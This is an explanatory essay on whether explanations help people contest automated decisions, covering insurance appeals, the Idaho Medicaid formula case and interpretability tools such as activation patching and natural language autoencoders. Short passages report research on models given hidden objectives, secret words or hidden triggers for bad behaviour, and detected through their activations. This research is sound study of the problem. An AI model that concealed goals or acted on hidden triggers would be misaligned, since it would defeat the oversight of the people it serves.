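A recent rule change may provide better evidence, because researchers will be able to compare appeals before and after it. Since 1 January 2026, insurers have had to give specific reasons when they deny prior authorization, according to California Insider. They must also publish figures on denials and appeals.

The results will be hard to interpret, though. A patient who reads that a scan is missing from her file may ask her doctor to send a new request, which wouldn't count as an appeal. Another may learn that her plan excludes the treatment and sensibly give up. Clear reasons could reduce the number of appeals while helping more people get what they are entitled to. A better test would be to send each patient either a vague or a specific letter at random and count how many in each group eventually receive the treatment. Tomaino and colleagues' field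 experiment with blocked purchases had a similar design, but neither of its messages gave customers a reason they could act on.

AI may also make it easier to write an appeal. KFF notes that new tools may help patients and doctors challenge denials, but that federal oversight may be difficult. A language model can turn a patient's notes into a formal letter and suggest which of the insurer's rules to cite. This would help someone who knows she has a case but finds the paperwork daunting. It would help less if she doesn't know she can appeal, and the tool can't supply medical records it doesn't have.

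Success rates for such tools will need the same caution as those for appeals in general, because people who seek out a tool may be more determined than others or have stronger cases. To show that the tool itself helps, a study would have to offer it to some people at random and also follow those who weren't offered it.

### Can lawyers use the explanations?

A person who can't use an explanation might take it to someone who can. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with legal experts who specialise in the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

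The experts considered a bank that uses an AI system to refuse credit. The researchers had trained a model on German credit data and used standard software to produce four kinds of explanation. One was a chart of the features that mattered most across all customers. The other three were specific to a single customer and included a feature-importance chart, a set of counterfactual explanations and a pair of decision rules. Each expert saw the general chart and two of the others for two customers whom the system had classed as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly.

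The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. One described a feature-importance chart as "too difficult for me". Another, discussing the general chart, doubted that anyone could "build up a coherent argument solely on this explanation". The experts preferred explanations of the individual decision, and several wanted plain text instead of charts.

Counterfactual explanations did somewhat better. A small majority of answers rated them suitable for contesting a decision, but the experts thought them inadequate for checking whether it was lawful and fair. One expert said this kind of explanation "seems great to make a customer happy", because it shows how to improve a future application, but couldn't see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. The expert was distinguishing recourse, which means getting a better result next time, from contesting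 the decision already made.

The experts gave much the same answers whether the refusal was correct or mistaken, and some said they would need the same information in either case. They might still have caught the mistake in a real dispute, because the researchers asked them to assess the explanations, not to build a case for the customer, and in the questionnaire they played the bank's legal adviser. Nine participants are too few to show how lawyers in general would do, but these were specialists, and an ordinary legal aid lawyer would probably find the charts no easier.

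One expert said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". CK did so in Austria. But lawyers who take on such a case may need a different kind of evidence.

### The Idaho budget formula

Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, raises a question that any lawyer in this field will face: on what grounds can anyone contest a result if the algorithm followed the process its developers gave it? *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about public benefits in Idaho, provides one answer.

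Idaho's Medicaid programme, public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live in the community. The state used a statistical formula to set each person's annual budget. When it cut many of these budgets, it sent the people affected notices that gave the new amount but did not adequately explain the change. The state initially refused to reveal the formula, claiming it was a trade secret.

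The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued on behalf of the people in the programme and won in two stages, which depended on different kinds of information. First, the courts stopped the state from reducing budgets without proper notice. The lawyers needed only the notices themselves for this stage, because their complaint was that the notices lacked a usable explanation. The victory protected people's budgets for a time but left the formula in place.

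To win, the lawyers had to get the formula and information about the data behind it, and have experts examine both. The experts found serious problems with the data and the statistics. In 2016, a federal judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated the participants' constitutional right to due process.

No one could have discovered this from an explanation of their own budget. A feature-importance explanation might have shown that a particular answer in someone's assessment had lowered the amount, and the person could have confirmed that the answer was correct. A counterfactual explanation would have shown which different answer would have raised the amount. Both explanations could have described the formula accurately even though the state should not have been using it.

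The formula was also far simpler than a modern machine learning model, and experts could examine it directly once the court had ordered the state to hand it over. Even so, the case took more than four years to reach that ruling and required lawyers and expert witnesses. Few individuals could have afforded such a case to challenge a single year's budget. Because it was a class action, the ruling also covered people who had never challenged their budgets.

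## What do lay people learn from a view inside a model?

Once the court had ordered Idaho to hand over its budget formula, experts could read it term by term and find its faults. They couldn't do that with a language model that ranks job applications. Even if an employer handed over the entire model, the experts would have billions of numbers, none labelled "age" or "education". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers do. Since 2024, a few teams have built these methods into tools for lay people and studied what users gained from them.

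### Reading a state as words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns each token of the text it receives into a list of numbers, then revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to choose the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

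People can't read an activation directly, but a technique called the logit lens makes it readable by applying the model's final conversion early, as if the model had to answer at that layer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this by giving an open model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At layer 20, the activation for "Tower" gives a ranking with "France" first and "Paris" third. An activation depends only on the text up to its own token, so the model had linked the tower with its location without using the rest of the sentence.

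The ranking is approximate. A word that comes first at one layer may be gone a few layers later, and information the model uses may never appear near the top. Newer methods, such as natural language autoencoders, describe an activation in whole sentences, but the logit lens has the advantage of using the model's own final step.

### Swapping a state between two runs

Finding "France" in an activation doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers test this by changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes, a technique called activation patching. It takes three runs:

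1. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations.
2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".
3. The model runs the Colosseum sentence again, but at layer 20 the researcher replaces the activation for the last piece of "Colosseum" with the saved activation for "Tower".

In the third run, the model completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris". The reasoning is like that of a counterfactual explanation, except that the researcher changes something inside the model instead of the input.

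Swapping this activation was enough to change the answer for this pair of sentences. This doesn't show that the model holds the information only there, or that the same place matters for other landmarks. To support a general claim, researchers repeat the swap across many layers, positions and pairs of sentences.

In a dispute, it would matter whether a model uses a piece of information or only holds it. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hiring model may detect an applicant's demographic details internally without those details affecting its recommendation. A rejected applicant who found "woman" in an activation would have a reason to investigate, but not yet evidence of discrimination.

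### A workshop for philosophy students

Before building a tool for lay people, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, none of whom had a background in machine learning research. The students worked through a tutorial on the logit lens in a programming notebook and then used it to explore a question of their own. Ten finished, and nine of those found signs of potentially interesting behaviour.

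One student looking for gender stereotypes gave the model a series of pairs, "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress", and left the last one, "pilot:", unfinished. Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model answered "co", presumably the start of "copilot". It looks like the model had suppressed a stereotype by the time it answered, but this could also be an accident of one prompt, and the student couldn't see how to "draw firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior". Another student produced more variations of a prompt than they could read.

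The students could write single prompts without much trouble but struggled to design experiments. A striking result from one prompt is weak evidence of how a model generally behaves, so researchers would follow up "steward" with hundreds of similar prompts and a comparison group. Someone contesting a decision would have the same difficulty designing such a test.

Several students noticed that the logit lens couldn't show them what the model used. One said it "merely" pointed to interesting behaviour. When asked what they wanted from a tool, some described an intervention much like activation patching. Some said they trusted the technique because of their conversations with the workshop's staff, not because of its output. These students were relying on other people's understanding, as Schmude and colleagues' participants did when they asked how the researcher would vote.

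Most students reported that they understood text generation better afterwards. Their confidence in explaining it rose in some cases but fell among those who had started out most confident. Since these students also made competent observations, Lincroft and colleagues think the students had corrected an overestimate of their own ability.

### Sixty-one beginners and two tools

The workshop led to PatchLens, a website that requires no programming. It shows a model's activations as a grid of words, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Clicking on a cell lists its ten highest-ranked words, and dragging a cell from one sentence's grid onto another's performs a swap. A guided tutorial supplies prompts the researchers have already checked, so a beginner's first experiments give a clear result.

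Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular website that lets people follow text through the components of a small, older model. They recruited 61 people online with no formal background in AI and randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer. After using their tool, participants answered thirteen multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

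| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Mental demand, out of 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |

In one question, someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, and it replies with a coherent account of its reasoning. Participants had to say what that account is. The correct answer was that the model generates the account the same way as any other text, so it may sound plausible but isn't a record of the steps the model took. This question belonged to one of the three topics on which PatchLens users did worst.

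### Why the scores don't settle the comparison

Transformer Explainer users got 1.22 more questions right on average than PatchLens users. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.34 fewer to 2.78 more, includes zero, so chance could account for the whole difference.

The tools may still have differed in how well they taught, because the interval also includes an advantage of two and a half questions for Transformer Explainer, which would be large on a test of thirteen. To conclude that two tools are about equal, researchers need an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters. With 61 people, this trial could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more. It rules out, with some confidence, only a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question.

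Other features of the trial make the gap harder to interpret. People assigned to Transformer Explainer were more interested in learning about AI at the start. One question used the term "weights", which appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial, and the gap shrinks to 0.91 without that question. Putting back six participants whom the researchers had excluded, mostly for giving inconsistent answers about their background, reduces the gap to 0.54. Transformer Explainer stays ahead in every version of the analysis.

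The trial also can't show whether either tool taught people anything, because participants took the test only once and all of them used a tool. Both groups scored above the three or so correct answers expected from guessing, but 52 of the 61 participants already used generative AI at least several times a week and may have known some of the answers beforehand.

There is better evidence that Transformer Explainer teaches its users. *Transformer Explainer* (2024), expanded for a conference in 2026, reports a trial with 90 beginners. Those who used the tool answered an average of 73.3% of seven quiz questions correctly, significantly more than those who read a blog post or watched a video. Video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as tool users did but scored no better than blog readers. One viewer gave a rating of 4 out of 5 but admitted to not remembering the details when the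 quiz began. The developers had excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mainly for not engaging with the material, so the results apply to motivated learners.

Self-ratings were little help in comparing the two tools in the PatchLens trial. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did but scored lower, and both differences could be due to chance. Within each group, people with higher self-ratings tended to score higher. But 15 of the 61 people gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics, so we can't tell from their ratings which topics they had failed to understand.

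### Asking their own questions

The clearest difference was that PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Both websites accept any text, but PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests at every stage that users try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running, and nine of its users never ran another. The result therefore shows that a tool's design can get beginners to experiment, but not that they learned more by doing so.

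Participants mostly adapted questions from the tutorial. The tutorial used the sentence "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" to show that a model has only the information in the prompt. One participant replaced the colour with a kind of pet. Others replaced the tutorial's landmarks with the capital of Australia or made up their own patterns of sums.

This could help people who have to question a system about a decision. Huang and Grote worried that applicants with a limited number of queries wouldn't know what to ask. The PatchLens users needed an example of a good question more than further technical knowledge. A bank might give Joan a template such as "What would the result be if this entry were removed?" and let her choose the entry, but she would still have to recognise the missed payment as false.

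PatchLens users found the work less mentally demanding than Transformer Explainer users did, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with one in ten Transformer Explainer users. Unfamiliar terms or assumed knowledge bothered 45% of Transformer Explainer users and about one in ten PatchLens users. Some participants still found swapping activations hard. One spent a long time on it and said, "I don't think I got it to work". A beginner whose swap leaves the answer unchanged can't easily tell whether the tool is broken, the prompts were badly chosen or the information was somewhere else in the model.

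### Directions that stand for traits

PatchLens users had to interpret activations themselves. Other tools leave users less to interpret because they measure one chosen quality, such as how empathetic a chatbot is likely to be. These tools rely on the finding that many qualities correspond to a direction in a model's activation space.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a simple way to find the direction for a character trait. Researchers collect activations from replies that express the trait and from replies that express its opposite. They average each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is the direction, written v, and a new activation, written a, then gets a score for how far it extends that way:

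score = (a · v) / (v · v)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and that empathetic replies averaged (4, 1) and cold ones (−2, 1). The direction would be (6, 0). A new activation of (3, 5) would score 18/36, or 0.5. The 5 has no effect because the two averages have the same second number. Real activations are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

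Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to a model's activations while it runs, which makes its replies more empathetic or, if the multiple is negative, colder. If this works, the direction affects the model's behaviour and is not just correlated with the trait.

### What a chatbot has inferred about its user

The forerunner of these tools for lay people was a dashboard that showed users what a chatbot had inferred about them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built it for an open model called LLaMa2Chat-13B. They trained simple classifiers to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's internal activations, using artificial conversations in which language models played different kinds of users.

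While people chatted, the dashboard showed the current estimate for each characteristic and its confidence level. Users could also set a characteristic to a fixed value, such as male for gender, and have the chatbot answer again. The controls used a different set of classifiers from the display because the controls' set changed the chatbot's answers more reliably.

Nineteen people tried it, asking for advice on a trip, an exercise plan and an outfit for a party. Sixteen were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. After six exchanges, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

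Nearly half the participants found answers that they considered biased. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day one after setting socioeconomic status to low. Three received fuller answers when they set their gender to male. Another, a woman who also got better answers with gender set to male, was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

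The dashboard could be useful even when the estimate it showed was wrong. One man saw that the chatbot had estimated his gender as female and was recommending dresses, so the dashboard correctly showed what was influencing the advice. Joan's missed payment is a similar case, because the bank's system was using something untrue about her and she was best placed to spot it. A dashboard might help in such a case because it shows an inference that the user never stated and that wouldn't appear in any file.

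Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had estimated their characteristics correctly. Discovering stereotyped answers often lowered their trust, as it should if explanations are to produce warranted trust. Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the estimates, though some still preferred seeing them to having them hidden.

Chen and colleagues designed the study to gather reactions and suggestions, and they didn't test whether people understood the chatbot better. The group was small and highly educated, so the study can't show how many people in general would notice the bias. Participants had the controls as well as the display, and much of what they discovered came from changing a setting and comparing two answers. They could have made a similar comparison on an ordinary chatbot by stating a different gender in the message, if they had thought to try it.

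### Trait scores for a home-made chatbot

A later experiment, reported in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), had a comparison group. Eighty American adults wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support, then talked to it for ten minutes. Before the conversation, about half saw a circular chart of the chatbot's likely traits, such as empathy, toxicity or sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). The software calculated the chart by scoring the activations that the instructions produced in the model, before the chatbot had answered anyone.

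People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again 6.05. Their trust in their chatbot didn't change by a significantly different amount from that of the group without the chart. They reported more trust at the end, 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13, a difference of just under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46), but they had also been slightly more trusting beforehand.

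The chart did not appear to help people design their chatbots or anticipate how the chatbots would behave. People who saw the chart and people who didn't revised their instructions about equally often and ended up with chatbots that had similar trait scores. Afterwards, those who had seen the chart felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

That last comparison concerns how well people thought they could predict the chatbot. All 80 participants also made predictions, rating how strongly their instructions would bring out each trait, but they did so before anyone saw the chart, so the experiment couldn't test whether the chart improved their predictions. Karny and colleagues used these predictions to argue that people need such a tool, since participants misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits the researchers could analyse. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic,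 more honest and less sycophantic than the scores indicated.

### When the score is treated as the truth

The finding that people misjudged their chatbots depends on the trait scores being accurate, because the researchers compared people's predictions with those scores. To check the scores, they had another language model write instructions expressing each trait at five levels, then compared the requested level with the score. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, a little over half for sycophancy, and only 34% for hallucination (a tendency to make things up).

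Even the better figures show only that the scores vary with the instructions a chatbot receives, not how the chatbot then behaved with participants. Karny and colleagues also chose the layer that best fit these same test instructions, which probably makes the results look better than they are. If someone predicted that a chatbot would be honest and the sycophancy score indicated otherwise, the score may have been wrong.

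The same team improved the method in a follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). It used a larger model and six traits, and the requested level of each trait now accounted for at least 90% of the variation in its scores. The 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations, the first without a chart. In the second, some saw a chart that stayed the same, some saw one that updated after every message, and the rest saw none. Afterwards they rated how the chatbot had behaved.

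This time, people who saw either chart gave ratings closer to the trait scores than people who saw none (d = −0.36, where a negative figure means less error), and the updating chart worked better than the fixed one (d = −0.32). Only people without a chart came to feel better at predicting the chatbot, and their trust also rose. In the FCA's experiment, confidence also rose without a gain in accuracy, but among people who were given fuller explanations.

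The study again judged participants' ratings against the trait scores, which some participants could now see on the screen. People tend to give ratings closer to a number they have been shown, whether or not it is right. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they couldn't simply copy the latest reading. This makes copying harder but doesn't show that the readings were correct.

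One participant asked for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. The replies read as supportive, and the participant, judging the text instead of the chart, gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score had been negative throughout, so the researchers counted this as a very large error. But the software took each score before the chatbot began its reply, and nobody had independently rated the replies that participants received, so it is unclear whether the activations showed a coldness that the words hid. For someone who wants a kind answer, it is hard to see why a reply that reads as kind should count as unempathetic.

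The scores sometimes matched a careful reader's judgment. Another participant saw a fixed chart that showed mild empathy but thought the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The hidden scores had turned sharply negative after the conversation moved to retirement savings, so the chart was out of date. The participant had noticed the change from the text alone.

### Nobody had a decision to contest

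Participants in these studies were learning how language models work, designing a chatbot or asking one for advice. None had lost a job or a benefit, and none had to work out whether a particular decision was wrong, find grounds for reversing it or convince a reviewer. The studies can therefore show that some lay people can use these tools and enjoy them, but not that a view inside a model helps anyone win an appeal.

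Few interfaces to models' internal workings are designed for lay people. Huang and colleagues list eleven, and only three are for lay users: the 2024 dashboard and the two trait displays. They also imagine a tool for investigating bias in hiring, but it would serve the people who review applications or audit the system, not the applicants.

The most encouraging result involves a different kind of user, the person behind the wheel of a self-driving car. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) explained a car's neural network in concepts that people understand. On a real self-driving car, these explanations helped the driver predict what the car would do and adjust their own behaviour. Unlike a driver, who can soon see whether a prediction was right, a refused applicant usually sees a single decision, after the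 model has produced it, and has to persuade somebody else to change it.

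## Could an account of a model's internals help someone challenge a decision?

It could help a refused applicant to learn that a language model had got a fact about her wrong, but she has little use for knowing how such models work in general. In a similar case, during the training of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Researchers examined the model's activations and found signs that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English, a mistake the user could have corrected in one sentence.

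A benefits agency might use a language model to read claimants' files and recommend decisions. Rosa, a hypothetical claimant, is out of work and volunteers at a food bank on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Her file includes the food bank's rota, which the model treats as evidence of a job, so it recommends refusing her claim. If the agency's letter drew on an account of the model's internals to say "the model treated you as employed", Rosa could reply with her tax record and a note from the food bank. No study has tested whether such an account can help a claimant in this way.

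Somebody would have to complete four steps before Rosa could receive that sentence and use it.

| Step | In Rosa's case |
|---|---|
| Measure an internal state | Record activations while the model reads her file |
| Put the state into words | "The claimant is in paid work" |
| Show that it caused this decision | The recommendation changes when the state changes |
| Match it to a ground for reversal | She had no paid work, and the rules make that decisive |

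### Measuring the right state

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can observe every number in a neural network exactly, a degree of access that few other sciences have to what they study. But it is hard to know which numbers to look at. A file of about twenty pages might contain ten thousand tokens, and the model computes an activation for each of them at every layer.

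The choice of layer can determine what a search finds. In one investigation, Anthropic researchers deliberately gave a model a hidden objective. A tool that read activations from just before the model's midpoint revealed the objective, but tools that read a later layer picked up only some of the resulting habits. If a search of Rosa's file turned up nothing about employment, the agency might have searched the wrong layer.

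Rosa couldn't do any of this herself. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) notes that most methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations, which owners of commercial models usually keep private. An agency that rents its model from a developer might not have access either.

### Describing a state in English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the most direct attempt at the second step, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, uses only that description to estimate the original activation. If the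 description leaves out something important, the estimate will be further from the original.

Both models train on the same rebuilding error:

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

h is the original activation and ĥ (read "h-hat") is the rebuilt one. The double bars with the small 2 mean subtracting the matching numbers, squaring the differences and adding them up. The reconstructor learns to reduce the error for the descriptions it receives, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

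To judge the result, the researchers compare the error with that of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always returns the average activation, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − error / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, the average was (1, 3), and the reconstructor rebuilt (3, 5) as (2, 4). The squared error would be 2, compared with 8 for using the average instead, so the score for this activation would be 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

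The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries of text passages, which another Claude model wrote when asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of these summaries. To check whether the two models were using a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, which suggests that it was using the ordinary meaning of the words.

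The method worked best in the case of the Russian replies. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's message reached the word "vodka", the first obvious cue, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in four other conversations, where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions referred to the right language well before the switch and hardly ever to other foreign languages. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data. They found that somebody had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, which confirmed their suspicion independently of the descriptions.

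### True themes and invented details

The descriptions also contain made-up details. When the model processed a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for their themes.

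If references to employment kept appearing as the model processed Rosa's file, they would be worth following up, unlike a single statement that she worked at a bakery in Leeds. But an agency that wanted its letter to look specific might well include the bakery, and Rosa would then waste her appeal disproving a job that the model had never attributed to her.

These accuracy checks covered only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Rosa needs a claim about what the model inferred from the text, and there is no record of that to check the claim against.

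Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful rebuilding can't fill this gap, because a description can pick out a state without correctly describing what the state does. They imagine a description with two claims: that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim might be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second could be false without making the rebuilt activation any worse. Similarly, the words "rota" and "Tuesday and Thursday shifts" might be enough to rebuild an activation from Rosa's file. The verbalizer could add "in paid work", the only words Rosa can use to challenge the decision, whether or not the model had drawn that conclusion.

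Some evidence supports this worry. Independent researchers trained autoencoders for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and varied the summaries they started from. When every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, training soon removed the irrelevant sentence. But an autoencoder that started from deliberately false summaries still explained 68% of the variance after training, compared with 70% for one trained normally, even though a judge model rated less than 1% of its claims as true. The autoencoders for Claude may be much more accurate, but this result shows that a good rebuilding score doesn't guarantee accuracy.

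Researchers are trying to make descriptions of a model's activations more accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the training so that a description has to fit a range of possible activations instead of a single point. This limited the growth of invented claims on three families of open models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for true claims about the text and a penalty for false ones. Accuracy improved considerably, but applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, so the researchers used it only briefly at the end.

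An appeal would also need a score for each claim in the description, because Rosa's case depends on one phrase and the rest could be accurate without helping her. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores each claim on whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. But a claim could meet both criteria even if the state it describes did not affect the decision.

### Asking an activation a question

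A reviewer might prefer to ask a direct question, such as "Does the model treat this claimant as employed?" In 2025, Anthropic described a tool for this called an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the other model had learned to give hints about a secret word but never to reveal it. Researchers gave the oracle that model's activations and asked for the word. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four such tasks.

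However, a question can lead the oracle to supply a conclusion that the model never reached. The 2025 work gives the example of a model that has encoded several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess people's backgrounds might make that inference itself. In Rosa's case, an oracle could infer from the rota that she had a job and attribute that conclusion to the agency's model.

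When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the question they put to oracles they had built, the scores shifted by up to 10% in either direction. One wording was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" Another was "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which is a leading question. The researchers had trained these oracles with a simple recipe and a narrow set of questions, so better ones may be less sensitive to wording. Still, an unprompted description is stronger evidence in this respect, as when the verbalizer mentioned Russian before anyone had suggested it.

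### Did the state cause the decision?

Even if the second step shows that the model represented Rosa as employed, the model might have refused her for another reason, because a model can encode information without using it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite language models that encode grammatical properties their task doesn't require.

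Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions of a model's activations to test whether the model used the information described. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the model's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then had the reconstructor turn both versions of the description into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Some other results were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

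This is good evidence that the state influenced the rhyme. A failed edit would be harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme, possibly because the plan was spread over several tokens or mattered more at another layer. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also reports that even closely rebuilt activations may not reproduce the associated behaviour. So if the agency changed "employed" to "unemployed" in a description and the model still recommended refusal, the agency couldn't conclude that the mistake had been harmless.

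Descriptions of a model's activations are, on their own, poor evidence of what caused its answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed a model 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A judge model then had to tell from a description of the activation whether the square had misled the first model. Their changes to the autoencoder improved results on most other tests but not on this one, and training beyond an early stage didn't help either. They suggest that an activation may hold little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

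*Would this change your answer?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested whether three tools that read activations could help predict if an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of them improved on reading the transcript alone. Of the claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6%. The same kinds of tools did help investigators find out what researchers had secretly trained a model to do, but Rosa's question is about the cause of one decision.

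The agency could test what caused the recommendation without looking inside the model. It could take the rota out of Rosa's file, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changed. If the file had 40 documents, the agency could remove each in turn. This would miss cases where two documents were each enough for a refusal, such as the rota and an old payslip, because removing either one would leave the other. To catch these, the agency would have to test all 780 pairs. If a description of the model's internals repeatedly mentioned employment, the agency would know to remove the employment documents together. Internals may therefore be most useful for choosing what to test.

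Even a successful removal doesn't show whether the model read the rota as evidence of a job or as evidence that Rosa was unavailable for work on two days a week. Hu and colleagues would call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They compare it with research on zebra finches, in which silencing one brain region stops the birds' song at once, while permanently destroying it disrupts the song only temporarily. The first result alone would give a misleading idea of what the region does.

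Rosa would need different evidence to answer each reading. Proof that she was unpaid would address only the first. The agency could add a line to the file stating that the shifts were unpaid and run the model again. If the model then recommended approval, the first reading would be much more likely.

### States with more than one name, or none

There may be more than one way to describe the same state. A sparse autoencoder, an older tool, breaks an activation down into a few features from a large learned list, and researchers then label each feature. Hu and colleagues point out that this breakdown isn't unique. One problem that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that the features change when researchers retrain the tool from a different random starting point.

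One analysis of Rosa's file might therefore find an internal feature labelled "has a job", and another might find "has regular weekly commitments". An agency defending its decision could choose the second, which gives her nothing to disprove. The two analyses may disagree less than they appear to. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the broader region of activation space covered by a set of features is more stable than the individual features, which is another reason to trust themes over details.

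Some computations may have no adequate description in words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for those that matter to a model's behaviour but that people can't understand even with effort. They say it is an open question how common such concepts are. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to express the trigger in words, even though other methods could detect it.

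Suppose the agency's model had refused Rosa because of a pattern in dates, sentence lengths and document order that no ordinary word describes. A verbalizer trained to write fluent English would still produce the closest phrase, which might be "unreliable claimant". Rosa would then be arguing against a reason that played no part in the refusal. In an honest letter, the agency would have to admit that it couldn't state the reason. That admission might help her more than a false reason would, because an agency that can't state its reason will find it hard to defend the refusal.

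The cause may also lie outside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a model from the larger system that runs it, which may include searches, fixed rules and other models. If the agency's software had retrieved another person's employment record and added it to the prompt, the model could have reasoned correctly from false information. An account of the model's activations would describe the result of that mistake, but its source would be in the retrieval log.

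### A claim that the claimant can disprove

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on what the recipient already understands and wants to do. In the case of the Russian replies, the engineers needed to know about the badly translated training data so they could fix it. This information would have meant nothing to the user, who only needed to know that the model had guessed the wrong native language.

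"It took you to be employed" suits Rosa for the same reason. She understands it, knows whether she was employed, and can get proof. If she wasn't, the agency based its decision on a factual error about her, which is a ground for challenge that reviewers recognise. As with Joan's missed payment, the mistake must also have affected the outcome, which it wouldn't have if Rosa's savings ruled her out anyway.

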